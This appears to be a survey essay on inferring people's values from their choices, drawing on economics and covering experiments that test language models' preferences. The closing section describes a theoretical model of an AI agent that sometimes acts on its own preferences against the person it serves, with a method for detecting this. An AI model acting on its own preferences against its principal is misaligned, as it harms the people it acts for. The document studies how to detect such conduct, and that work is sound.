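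When applied to many years of data from the British Family Expenditure Survey, the method gave tight bounds on changes in the true cost of living for periods in which the data were consistent with utility maximisation. The true cost of living is the cost of staying equally well off as prices change. An earlier version, *Non-Parametric Engel Curves and Revealed Preference*, reports simulations in which the tests had considerable power against some kinds of departure from utility maximisation but not others, so even a well-designed series of budgets can miss some kinds of inconsistency.

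The same idea improves forecasts. In *Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses*, Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2008) combine expansion paths with revealed preference to find the tightest possible bounds on how consumers will respond to new prices, given a limited number of past prices. The bounds can differ between richer and poorer households.

The gym example from an earlier section shows why the budget matters for forecasting. At the gym, the person could just afford either of the earlier bundles, (4, 3) and (3, 4), and those earlier choices limited the gym choice to a seventh of the budget line. If the hotel's budget had been three times larger and the person had chosen (12, 9), that choice would have ruled out nothing at the gym, because the person could not have afforded that bundle there.

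### Ten near-copies or two contrasting tasks

Suppose an assistant still has to decide between the two explanations in the shop example, a one-off penalty of 9 minutes and a weekly penalty of 1 minute. It can watch the person deal with ten shops that have a 1% chance of deleting the address each week, or with two shops that always delete it after one week.

| Type of shop | Cost if the penalty is one-off | Cost if the penalty is weekly | Offers that separate the two |
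|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of deletion each week | 9 minutes | 8.3 minutes | Between 8.3 and 9 minutes |
| Deletion after one week | 9 minutes | 0.9 minutes | Between 0.9 and 9 minutes |

If the time saved is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 minutes, each of the ten near-copies has about a 4% chance of settling the question, and the chance that at least one of them does is about 32%. The chance that at least one of the two contrasting shops settles it is about 65%. An assistant that could also choose the offer would need only one of these two shops, because an offer of 5 minutes there would settle the question.

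The shops have to differ in how likely they are to delete the person's address. Ten shops that sold completely different things but all kept addresses for ever would not help. Which differences matter also depends on where the assistant will have to act. If every shop the person uses in future has at most a 1% weekly chance of deleting their address, the assistant doesn't need the contrasting shops, because the person would lose less than a minute each time it confused the two penalties.

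## When people choose inconsistently or by mistake

Most of the results so far assume that people always pick the option they like best and that their values never change. In practice, people make random slips that are unlikely to recur, have biases that push their choices the same way every time, and sometimes change their minds. The person who chose (2, 4) at the hotel and (4, 2) at the clinic may have slipped once, may overvalue whatever each service advertises most, or may have come to care less about privacy between the two visits. A learner should discount a slip, correct for a bias, and trust the newer choice after a change of mind, but it can't tell from these two choices alone which of these happened.

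### Measuring how inconsistent the choices are

A GARP test gives only a pass or a fail. Dziewulski and colleagues describe Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, from 1973, as arguably the most common measure of how serious a failure is. At an efficiency level of e, someone who spends 10 on a bundle reveals that it is at least as good as any bundle that costs up to 10e, rather than up to 10. The index is the highest e, up to 1, at which the choices satisfy GARP.

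In the inconsistent choices at the hotel and clinic, each bundle cost 10 where the person chose it and 8 in the other place. If e is above 0.8, 10e is more than 8, so each choice still reveals that the chosen bundle is strictly better than the other. If e is exactly 0.8, 10e equals 8, so neither choice reveals a strict preference. The contradiction then disappears, so the index is 0.8.

This means the person wasted at least a fifth of the budget in at least one task, whatever increasing utility function they have. For example, if their utility is the smaller of m + 2k and 2m + k, both bundles give a utility of 8, and the person could have reached that utility in either task by spending 8 instead of 10.

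*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) objects that no utility function fits inconsistent choices, so it is unclear what the person has wasted. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) replies that the index has a clear meaning if we think of the person as someone who tries to reach a level of utility as cheaply as possible but overspends. Binary search finds the index quickly.

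For a learner, the index has two drawbacks. It depends on the worst inconsistency, so someone who made 98 more choices without another contradiction would still score 0.8. Houtman and Maks instead look for the largest set of choices that are consistent with each other, here 99 out of 100, but this takes much more computation. The index also depends on the budgets. No one can score below 0.5 on the hotel and clinic budgets, even by choosing (0, 5) at the hotel and (5, 0) at the clinic, and everyone scores 1 on budgets that never cross.

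### The preference that the fewest choices contradict

A learner acting for someone who sometimes makes mistakes needs an estimate of that person's preferences as well as a score. Chambers and colleagues propose picking, from the preference relations the learner considers, the one that the fewest choices contradict.

Suppose eight services offer a person 4, 6, 8, 10, 14, 16, 20 and 30 minutes for one detail. The person accepts 6, 14, 16 and 30 minutes and refuses the rest. Let w be the number of minutes that a detail is worth. Accepting 6 minutes implies that w is at most 6, and refusing 20 implies that w is at least 20, so no value of w fits all eight choices.

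| Value of a detail (w) | Choices that contradict it |
|---|---|
| 4 to 6 minutes | 3 |
| 6 to 8 minutes | 4 |
| 8 to 10 minutes | 3 |
| 10 to 14 minutes | 2 |
| 14 to 16 minutes | 3 |
| 16 to 20 minutes | 4 |
| 20 to 30 minutes | 3 |

Values below 4 or above 30 contradict four choices. The estimate is therefore between 10 and 14 minutes, and the learner treats the choices at 6 and 20 minutes as mistakes.

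Chambers and colleagues prove that this estimate converges to the person's true preferences if the learner draws the options at random and the person is more likely to choose the better option than the worse one in every pair. The result also requires that the class of preferences meet the conditions described earlier, that the draws eventually cover every region of options, and that ties have zero probability. The learner doesn't need to know how often the person makes mistakes, and the error rate can differ from pair to pair.

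In the long run, a wrong estimate contradicts more choices than the true value does. Suppose w is really 12, offers are spread evenly between 0 and 40 minutes, and the person chooses by mistake 20% of the time. The true value then contradicts 20% of choices. An estimate of 16 implies a different choice only for offers between 12 and 16 minutes, which are a tenth of all offers. It contradicts 80% of choices there and 20% elsewhere, or 26% overall, which is 6 percentage points more than the true value.

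The number of choices needed depends on this lead. Let r be the smallest lead that the true preference has over any preference at least a given distance away. To get within that distance with probability 1 − δ, the learner needs a number of choices of at most the order

(1/r²) · ln(1/δ)

This rate requires the class to have a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of choices for which every possible combination of answers fits some preference in the class. If utility is m + wk, the VC dimension is 1, because anyone who accepts 8 minutes for a detail would also accept 16, whatever the value of w.

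| Slip rate | Lead over an estimate 4 minutes off | 1/r² | Lead over an estimate 2 minutes off | 1/r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 points | 278 | 3 points | 1,111 |
| 40% | 2 points | 2,500 | 1 point | 10,000 |
| 45% | 1 point | 10,000 | 0.5 points | 40,000 |

These figures leave out constants, so they are useful only for comparison. The amount of data needed is manageable when slips are rare, but it rises steeply as choices approach coin tosses. Richer classes of preferences also require more data. For expected utility over three prizes, with a slip rate that stays clearly below one half, Chambers and colleagues derive an upper limit that grows with the sixteenth power of the precision, so halving the error multiplies the limit by 65,536. The estimator may need much less data than this.

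The method fails if the person picks the worse option more often than not in some kinds of task. The learner then converges on the wrong preference, and extra data can't correct it.

### When a bias looks like a value

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and bad habits. A learner can observe only the resulting policy, p(R).

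For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns one into the other. The proof is trivial, because the planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy. Here are three ways to explain someone who always refuses to share their details:

| What the person wants | How they choose | What an assistant serving that goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | They pick the best option | Refuse |
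| Nothing in particular | They refuse out of habit | Anything |
| To give away their details | They always pick the worst option | Share everything |

Earlier sections covered ambiguities that a learner could resolve by watching the person in enough environments. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows the person's whole policy, yet all three explanations still fit. They cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that if any reward function is possible, then for any learner there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible regret.

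The second and third explanations seem absurd, and a natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. A short piece of code can work out the policy from any pair (p, R) by applying p to R. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
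2. Another short piece of code can turn the policy into a pair like the second row, with a reward of zero and a planner that always outputs the policy. This absurd pair is therefore almost as simple as any pair can be.
3. Replacing R by −R, and making the planner reverse the sign of whatever it receives, adds almost nothing to the length. The true explanation is therefore about as simple as its exact opposite.

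They also argue that the true explanation is probably more complex than the absurd ones, since it has to specify every bias and its strength. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their claim about complexity is a conjecture, and the whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation is very short. But the third step is enough to show that a general preference for simplicity won't reveal whether someone is pursuing a goal or its opposite.

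More ordinary biases cause the same problem. Suppose sharing a detail causes the person 12 minutes of trouble a month later, but they give later outcomes half their proper weight. They will share a detail whenever doing so saves more than 6 minutes today. A learner that starts with a range of 0 to 32 minutes and halves it each time will first offer to save them 16 minutes, then 8, and the person will accept both offers. After these two tasks, the range is 0 to 8, which no longer includes 12. After ten tasks, the range is about 0.03 minutes wide and contains 6. The learner is almost certain of the wrong answer, and it will share a detail to save 7 minutes, leaving the person 5 minutes worse off.

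The learner can't make progress if every task has an immediate benefit and a delayed cost. But if the person decides a month before the saving, both outcomes lie in the future and get half weight, so the person will refuse any offer below 12 minutes. The learner can then infer that timing affects the person's choices, but not which choices are mistaken, because people in a hurry may really value a minute today twice as much as a minute later.

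Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which observation alone can't supply. In a follow-up essay, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong considers a poker player who calls a bet either because she wants money and expects to win, or because she loves her opponent and expects to lose. We would normally tell which by watching what she does elsewhere, but Armstrong points out that this works only because we already assume she thinks much as other people do.

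Armstrong calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because people largely agree about each other's motives and a learner could adopt the assumptions they share. A commenter objected that these assumptions are as hard to extract as the preferences. Armstrong agreed, but thought looking inside the mind could solve the problem, since two people can behave identically for different reasons. He acknowledged that the necessary neuroscience is still mostly science fiction.

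### Comparing choices made under different conditions

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) rank options without deciding which choices are mistakes. They separate the options from ancillary conditions, which are features of the situation that may affect the choice but that an outside adviser treats as irrelevant to the person's welfare. Examples include the timing of the decision, the order of the options and which one is the default. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

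In the previous example, the person accepts offers above 12 minutes and refuses offers below 6, no matter when they decide. For offers in between, the answer depends on the timing, so Bernheim and Rangel leave the options unranked. An assistant that followed this approach would assume that w is between 6 and 12. If it received an offer of 9 minutes, accepting or refusing would lose the person at most 3 minutes.

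This ranking never contains a cycle, even if the person's choices do. Suppose it placed A above B, B above C and C above A. The person would then never choose B when A is available, C when B is available, or A when C is available, so they could choose nothing from a set of all three. Bernheim and Rangel rule this out by assuming that the person always chooses something from any finite set. They also prove that any other ranking that never overrules a choice ranks fewer pairs of options than theirs.

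Because of this caution, the ranking may leave most comparisons undecided. Suppose the trouble from losing a detail comes three months after the saving instead of one. The range for w widens to between 1.5 and 12 minutes, because intermediate offers can tempt the person into a poor deal. If they expect to give in next month to an offer slightly above 3 minutes, they may take slightly more than 1.5 minutes now. Bernheim and Rangel note that when people are noticeably impatient from one day to the next, the ranking may be useful only over short periods. They allow an analyst to discard choices made when the person was confused or manipulated, but the analyst must judge which choices those are.

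Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, object that this kind of ranking becomes less informative as the learner sees more of the person's behaviour. They suggest guessing what distorts the person's choices, then working out which underlying preferences would produce the data.

In Rubinstein and Salant's example, someone always sees options a, b and c in that order. On Mondays the person chooses as though ranking c first, then a, then b, and on Fridays as though ranking a first, then c, then b. Bernheim and Rangel's method can't rank a against c. Rubinstein and Salant suppose that the person takes the first option that seems good enough and, if none does, goes back and picks the best. On Mondays the person passes over a and b to reach c, so only c can have been good enough, and c must be better than a. On Fridays the person has lower standards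 and stops at a. The only underlying ranking that fits both days is c, then a, then b.

Data can refute such a guess. For example, suppose we guess that someone who finds nothing good enough has to take the last option they looked at. On Mondays they would choose b from a and b, but this person chooses a. However, several guesses may fit the data and lead to different conclusions. Rubinstein and Salant construct a case in which someone ranks b above a on both occasions, yet a plausible theory of their errors implies that a is really better.

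Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the idea that behind each person's mistakes is a rational agent with coherent preferences. If they are right, correcting for the mistakes may not leave one coherent set of preferences for the learner to find.

### When a known bias helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person can often be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, if the learner knows how the person is irrational.

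In the first section, repeating the app's offer of 10 minutes for a phone number could not distinguish w = 12 from w = 50. It can if people make mistakes more often when less is at stake, because how often they refuse then depends on how much they care. Under the standard model of this behaviour, with the level of randomness set to 0.05 per minute, someone with w = 12 refuses 52% of the time and someone with w = 50 refuses 88% of the time.

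Systematic biases can also help reveal preferences. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a rational driver merges the same way whether or not they like to drive fast, while a short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't.

They tested this in 20 random environments with ten states and two actions, where the learner had to identify the true reward among 64 candidates. They simulated eight types of irrationality, including excessive optimism, short-sightedness and treating losses differently from gains. Given enough behaviour to observe, the learner did better with an irrational person than with a rational one for at least one level of severity of every type except the last of these. The results were similar in a more structured grid.

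In each case, the learner knew the exact type and severity of the bias. A learner that instead wrongly assumed people were rational apart from random slips sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. A learner that knew the type of bias but only roughly how strong it was still did better than one that assumed random slips. In the example of delayed costs, a learner that knew the person halved later outcomes would double its estimate from 6 to 12. The learner has to get that knowledge from something other than the person's choices in those tasks, so Chan and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's.

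### When preferences change

A learner can't treat every inconsistency as an error, because people also revise their values. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how often people change their answers to a moral question over a few days.

Participants read descriptions of two hypothetical patients and chose which one should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as the number of dependent children, the years of life the patient would gain and past violent crimes. Participants could complete up to five sessions of 60 comparisons, spread over as much as two weeks. Six of these comparisons appeared twice in every session, in a different layout each time. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed all the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

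When participants saw the same comparison again, they changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs, when they took more features into account and when they took longer to decide. These patterns suggest that the changes weren't just careless clicks.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The models from two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some people were much less stable than others. When they trained a neural network on each participant's answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. Predictions for the unstable group usually got worse as more time passed after training.

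Participants with stable answers gradually relied on fewer features. If they were getting tired, a learner should trust their earlier answers, but if they were working out what mattered to them, it should trust the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons. The study spanned only days and asked members of the public to make hypothetical decisions, so it doesn't show how much values change over years or when the consequences are real.

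The right response to an inconsistency depends on its cause. Suppose offers are spread evenly, and a person who never makes mistakes values a detail at 12 minutes for the first thousand tasks and at 20 minutes after that. The fewest-contradictions estimate will stay at 12 until the new choices outnumber the old ones, which takes about another thousand tasks. A learner that used only the last hundred choices would switch to 20 after about fifty tasks, but because it uses so few choices, it would be far less accurate for someone who often makes mistakes and whose values never change.

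### Whether preferences can stand in for values

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that preferences would be a poor stand-in for values even if people chose without error. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and a utility function leaves those reasons out. Suppose two people would each spend up to 12 minutes to keep their phone number private, one because she dislikes sales calls and the other because she is hiding from a violent former partner. They may make the same choices at every shop, but they will disagree about a service that never calls anyone but prints its customers' numbers in a directory.

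Some values may also be impossible to compare. Someone may be unable to say whether keeping a medical record private is better or worse than saving 40 minutes, and still be unable to decide if the offer rises to 45. They aren't indifferent, because then the extra 5 minutes would make them prefer saving the time. If an app makes them choose, the learner will record a preference they don't have.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant. Everyone affected would help negotiate these standards. They accept that learning a reward function can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another.

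Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, renewed the objection after reading 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% of the papers didn't define values, 82% used preferences in place of values and 87% relied on some form of utility maximisation. These figures probably overstate how common the approach is in the field, because they found the papers through citations of four influential works, all of which trained models on human preferences. The figures also don't show that the approach fails.

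A defender can answer that choices need only be evidence about values, not the values themselves. The two people who put the same price on their phone numbers differ over a feature that the learner left out, and a task with a public directory would reveal the difference. The learner can handle values that are hard to compare by keeping a range for w and asking the person whenever the answer depends on where in that range w lies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include utilities with a range of values among their own alternatives. A defender can add that someone still has to find out which standards people would agree to, and that what people say about standards is also behaviour, subject to slips and biases.

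These answers work best for tasks like trading minutes for details, where there are few features and people can readily compare them. In other tasks, the learner must identify the missing feature before it can design a task to test it, whereas the person in hiding could explain her reason in one sentence. Choices also can't show whether a preference is acceptable. If someone is happy to save time by handing over a friend's details, every utility function that fits their choices will assign higher utility to doing so. A defender could add a rule against it, but that rule would have to come from something other than the person's choices.

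## Experiments with language models

Today, an assistant that learns from a person's choices is likely to be a language model. Researchers have studied how well these models predict a person's next choice, whether the models' own choices fit a utility function, and how they choose on someone else's behalf. None of these studies measures how many tasks a model needs to reliably estimate a person's common values, but several test assumptions behind such a count. Newer models, which may behave differently, have replaced most of those tested.

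### Learning a value or a surface feature

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested which explanation a model picks when two fit a person's choices equally well. The paper gives the example of a healthcare assistant that sees someone repeatedly choose doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to be family doctors. The assistant could conclude that the person wants a say in their treatment or that they like family doctors. The two conclusions lead to different advice about a specialist who explains things well.

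The benchmark deliberately ties eleven values, such as justice, avoiding harm and tradition, to twenty pairs of surface features that human raters considered shallow, such as formal and informal language. Suppose a user repeatedly picks an AI tool that avoids harm and writes formally over one that acts justly and writes informally. The model reads 5, 20 or 40 such choices, then predicts whether the user would pick a tool that avoids harm but writes informally, or one that acts justly but writes formally. Its score is the share of predictions that follow the value.

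Ashkinaze and colleagues published results in November 2025 for nine models, each tested on 12,000 questions. The average score was 0.30, and every model followed the surface feature more often than the value.

| Model | Asked to reason step by step | Basic prompt | Told to follow the underlying value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
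| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The smaller model scored higher in three of five comparisons between models from the same family, and the average gap was only 0.07.

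The number of examples hardly mattered either. Models scored 0.31 with 5 examples and 0.30 with 20 or 40, as the theory predicts. Let V be how much more the user cares about the favoured value than about the other one, and let F be how much more they like the favoured feature. If the two add up, every example shows only that V + F is at least zero. The answer to the test question depends on whether V − F is positive or negative. More examples of the same kind can't settle that, but one example with the favoured value and the favoured feature in different options could.

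The score of 0.30 therefore measures which way a model guesses when the data don't settle the choice, and a model with no leaning would score 0.5. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always reasonable to predict the choice that follows the value. But when they explicitly told the models to do so, the average rose only to 0.33. Step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 0.25, apparently because the models kept mentioning the surface features.

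The models did well on a separate task in which the researchers told them which values the options represented. This suggests they had trouble working out which value explained a pattern of choices. Most of the theory in earlier sections assumes that the learner already knows the relevant features and only has to estimate their weights.

Values and surface features coincide perfectly in the benchmark's examples, which rarely happens in practice. Without choices that separate the two, the benchmark can't show how many such choices a model would need to correct a wrong guess.

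### Practising on consistent consumers

*GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, March 2026) tested whether training a model on choices by consistent choosers helps it predict real people's choices. It used Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts series of numbers and doesn't process language.

The training data came from 50,000 artificial consumers, each of whom chose among three goods at 50 sets of prices. At each set of prices, a program split the budget at random and kept the split only if the consumer's choices so far still satisfied GARP. By Afriat's theorem, each consumer's choices therefore fit some utility function, so the data covered a wide range of utility functions without anyone having to write one down.

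Aguiar and Kashaev then tested the model on 154 people from an earlier laboratory experiment. They gave it each person's first 35 choices and the prices that person would face next, and it forecast the next 1, 5, 10 or 15 choices. The table shows the average distance between the forecast bundle and the chosen one.

| Choices forecast | Random bundle within the budget | Chronos-2 before training | Chronos-2 after training |
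|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.5 | 20.5 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 30.0 | 17.0 | 14.0 |
| 10 | 29.8 | 16.8 | 13.9 |
| 15 | 30.0 | 17.3 | 14.2 |

Training reduced the error by 31% for a single choice and by 17 to 18% for longer series. It helped even though only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP themselves. Forecasts of ten choices improved for 121 people and got worse for 33.

The result may not be due to GARP. Someone who splits a fixed budget at random still buys less of a good, on average, when its price rises, so the model could have learned this pattern from random choices that nobody had checked for consistency. Training another copy on such choices would show how much GARP adds, but Aguiar and Kashaev compared their model only with the untrained version and with random bundles.

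The task is close to an assistant's, because the model has to predict one person's choices at new prices. But the model was always given 35 earlier choices, so we can't tell whether 10 would have been enough. The model also produces a forecast instead of a set of utility functions, so an assistant couldn't use that forecast to calculate its largest possible regret.

### Testing a model's own choices

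Economists have also given language models the tests they use on consumers. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to divide 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices. In the four versions, each repeated 100 times, the goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for oneself and for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The table shows the average efficiency index, which is 1 when choices satisfy GARP.

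| Version | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Same budgets, prices reworded | Choice from 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the original wording, the model was more consistent than people. The test had high power against random choice, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. But Andrews points out that it used only two goods and relatively few budgets. With two goods, any inconsistent chain of choices contains two that contradict each other, so the test could not reveal the longer cycles, possible with three goods, in which no two choices do.

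The rewording gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point, which left every budget unchanged. People's choices also became less consistent in some versions, but the model's consistency fell more. No increasing utility function closely fits the model's choices under the new wording, so one fitted to its choices under the original wording can't predict them well. A learner that had seen only the original wording would have had no evidence of this inconsistency.

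Even when the model's choices were consistent, its preferences differed from people's. When sharing money, it gave its own payment an estimated weight of 0.51, while human participants gave theirs 0.74. If it had chosen on the participants' behalf, it would probably have given away more of their money than they wanted. Its estimated preferences stayed much the same when Chen and colleagues told it to act as a young child or an elderly person.

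Moral views are harder to test because they have no prices, and stronger agreement with a statement isn't always better. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2024) adapts the method to address both problems. In October 2024, Seror asked 39 models to rate five statements from 0 to 5, including one that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone emotional harm. In 160 further rounds, each model chose one of 100 complete sets of ratings. A linear constraint, like a budget, forced the model to trade movement on one rating against movement on the others. The direction of movement and the rate of exchange varied between rounds.

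The 100 options were a random sample of those that met the constraint, so they might not include the one a consistent model would prefer. Seror therefore didn't require models to satisfy GARP exactly. For each model, Seror simulated 1,000 choosers picking at random from the same lists. The model passed at the 5% level if at most 5% of these choosers had an efficiency index at least as high as the model's.

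In Seror's results, revised in April 2025, seven of the 39 models passed: Gemini 1.5 Flash (an experimental version), Claude 3 Sonnet, a GPT-4 preview, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen1.5 110B and Mixtral 8x22B. If all 39 had chosen at random, we would expect about two to pass. This is evidence that some of the models had roughly stable preferences, but it doesn't show which ones.

To see whether the seven models shared moral preferences, Seror created 500 datasets, each with 20 rounds from every model. In each dataset, an algorithm found the largest group of models whose pooled choices satisfied GARP at an efficiency level of 0.333. It set that group aside and repeated the search among the remaining models. Each pair of models ended up in the same group in 24% to 48% of the datasets.

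Seror interprets this as a shared core of moral reasoning with some variation, but the test was very lenient. At an efficiency level of 0.333, a choice reveals a preference only over options that cost at most a third as much as the chosen one, so models with quite different preferences can pass the test together. It is also hard to judge whether 24% or 48% is high without knowing how often random choosers would end up in the same group.

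### Training a model to be consistent

In the August 2026 version of *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes using axioms such as GARP to train models as well as test them. A developer would give a model many invented budgets and penalise it by 1 minus its efficiency index, without having to supply the right answers. If the model's choices satisfy GARP, Afriat's theorem implies that no other test on the same data could rule out that it is maximising a utility function.

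Andrews applies the same idea to beliefs. Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance to rain tomorrow and a 60% chance to no rain. Someone could bet against both outcomes at the model's odds and make money overall whatever happened. With total stakes of $1, the guaranteed profit would be 10 cents, and this amount is the penalty.

Aguiar and Kashaev object that a GARP penalty could interfere with training in unexpected ways and that someone has to choose its weight. They also cite evidence that the efficiency index is an unreliable measure of a person's rationality.

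A penalty for inconsistency can't teach a model one particular person's values. Suppose a private detail is worth 12 minutes to someone. An assistant that always treats it as worth 50 minutes incurs no penalty, while one that usually treats it as worth 12 but occasionally departs from that value may be penalized. Andrews therefore recommends using these penalties alongside other training signals.

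### Whether fitted preferences predict behaviour

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (May 2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues fitted preferences to medical decisions by GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The cases covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. For each case, a model estimated the probability of a particular diagnosis. In a separate prompt, it decided whether to make that diagnosis, rule it out or defer.

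The researchers needed the probability because the same decision can reflect different values. Leaving deferral aside, a model that diagnoses a disease when it assigns it a 25% probability must treat a missed case as at least three times as bad as a false alarm. At 60%, the same diagnosis is compatible with treating the two errors as equally bad.

Yamin and colleagues estimated how large a penalty each model attached to missed cases, false alarms and deferrals. They then counted how many of the model's decisions matched the best choice under those penalties, and compared this with the penalties the model itself reported.

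| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs when the prompt gave the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 99% |

The fitted costs described the decisions better than the models' own reports did, although only slightly for Llama. The comparison favored the fitted costs, because the researchers had fitted them to those same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some tasks, which any sufficiently low cost of deferral would explain. Those choices are therefore weak evidence of how a model weighs missed cases against false alarms.

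The fitted costs were not stable. Telling a model the true probability should have changed only its beliefs, but it also made the model less willing to defer, so Yamin and colleagues could not predict how much this information would help by assuming that the costs stayed the same. The correlation between predicted and actual benefit was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when they used costs fitted to the new decisions, but an observer would have those costs only after the decisions were made.

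They also told the models which costs to use. The fitted costs usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much, and they sometimes moved the wrong way. The predicted benefit of these instructions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual benefit, so the original fit had some predictive value.

*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, November 2026) tested whether preferences measured in one kind of task carry over to another. The study covered 54 models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Moonshot and xAI released between January 2025 and July 2026. It kept the 29 that were capable and consistent enough for their scores to be meaningful.

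Each model answered survey questions about activities such as skydiving, chose between lotteries and certain payments, and advised people on real dilemmas, such as whether to start a new career. Models that seemed more willing to take risks in the survey also gave riskier advice, but their lottery choices did not predict their advice. Five newer models (Gemini 4 Argon, the Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5, and the Sol and Terra versions of GPT-6.1) roughly fitted the same relationship between survey answers and advice.

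With prizes of $10, many models treated the lotteries as arithmetic problems and picked the option with the higher expected value. Prizes of $1,000 or more revealed differences between the models, but those differences still didn't predict their advice. An observer would therefore have learned little about how a model advises people by watching it choose among more lotteries, however consistent its choices were. The study compares models with each other, so it doesn't show that a survey can determine any one model's utility function.

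### Choosing on someone's behalf

An AI that acts for someone may sometimes follow that person's preferences and sometimes its own. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, works out when an observer can tell the two apart. The March 2026 paper is theoretical and doesn't test any models.

Suleymanov calls the set of available options a menu. In the Luce Alignment Model, the probability that the AI chooses option x from menu S is

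P(x, S) = α · u(x)/u(S) + (1 − α) · v(x)/v(S)

Here u is the person's utility function, v is the AI's own, and u(S) and v(S) are their totals over the menu S. With probability α, the AI chooses as the person would, picking each option in proportion to its utility for the person. Otherwise, it picks in proportion to its own utilities. Suleymanov calls α the AI's compliance and the similarity of u and v its alignment.

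An AI that shares a person's preferences and one that only defers to that person make the same choices while both comply. If they become less compliant, the first will keep making those choices, while the second may start to act against the person's wishes.

One of Suleymanov's examples can describe a choice between a private, a standard and a fast delivery service. The person's utilities for these are 3, 2 and 1, the AI's are 1, 2 and 3, and α is one half. The table lists the probabilities of each choice in the same order.

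| Chooser | All three services available | Private and standard only |
|---|---|---|
| The person | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 3/5, 2/5 |
| The AI following its own preferences | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| The AI acting for the person | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 7/15, 8/15 |

The person chooses private over standard at odds of 3:2, and the AI's own preferences give odds of 1:2, whether or not the fast service is available. But removing the fast service changes the mixture's odds from 1:1 to 7:8. The choices that had gone to the fast service go mostly to standard, because the AI's own preferences favour standard over private. Suleymanov proves that the mixture's odds differ between some menus if and only if u and v differ and α is strictly between 0 and 1.

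An observer who also sees the person's choices can use this change to find α. Let a and h be the AI's and the person's probabilities, S and T the larger and smaller menus, and x and y the private and standard services. Then

α = [a(x,S)·a(y,T) − a(y,S)·a(x,T)] / [a(x,S)·h(y,T) + h(x,S)·a(y,T) − a(y,S)·h(x,T) − h(y,S)·a(x,T)]

In the example, this is 1/45 divided by 2/45, or one half. Removing the person's half of the mixture then leaves the AI's own choices, which reveal v.

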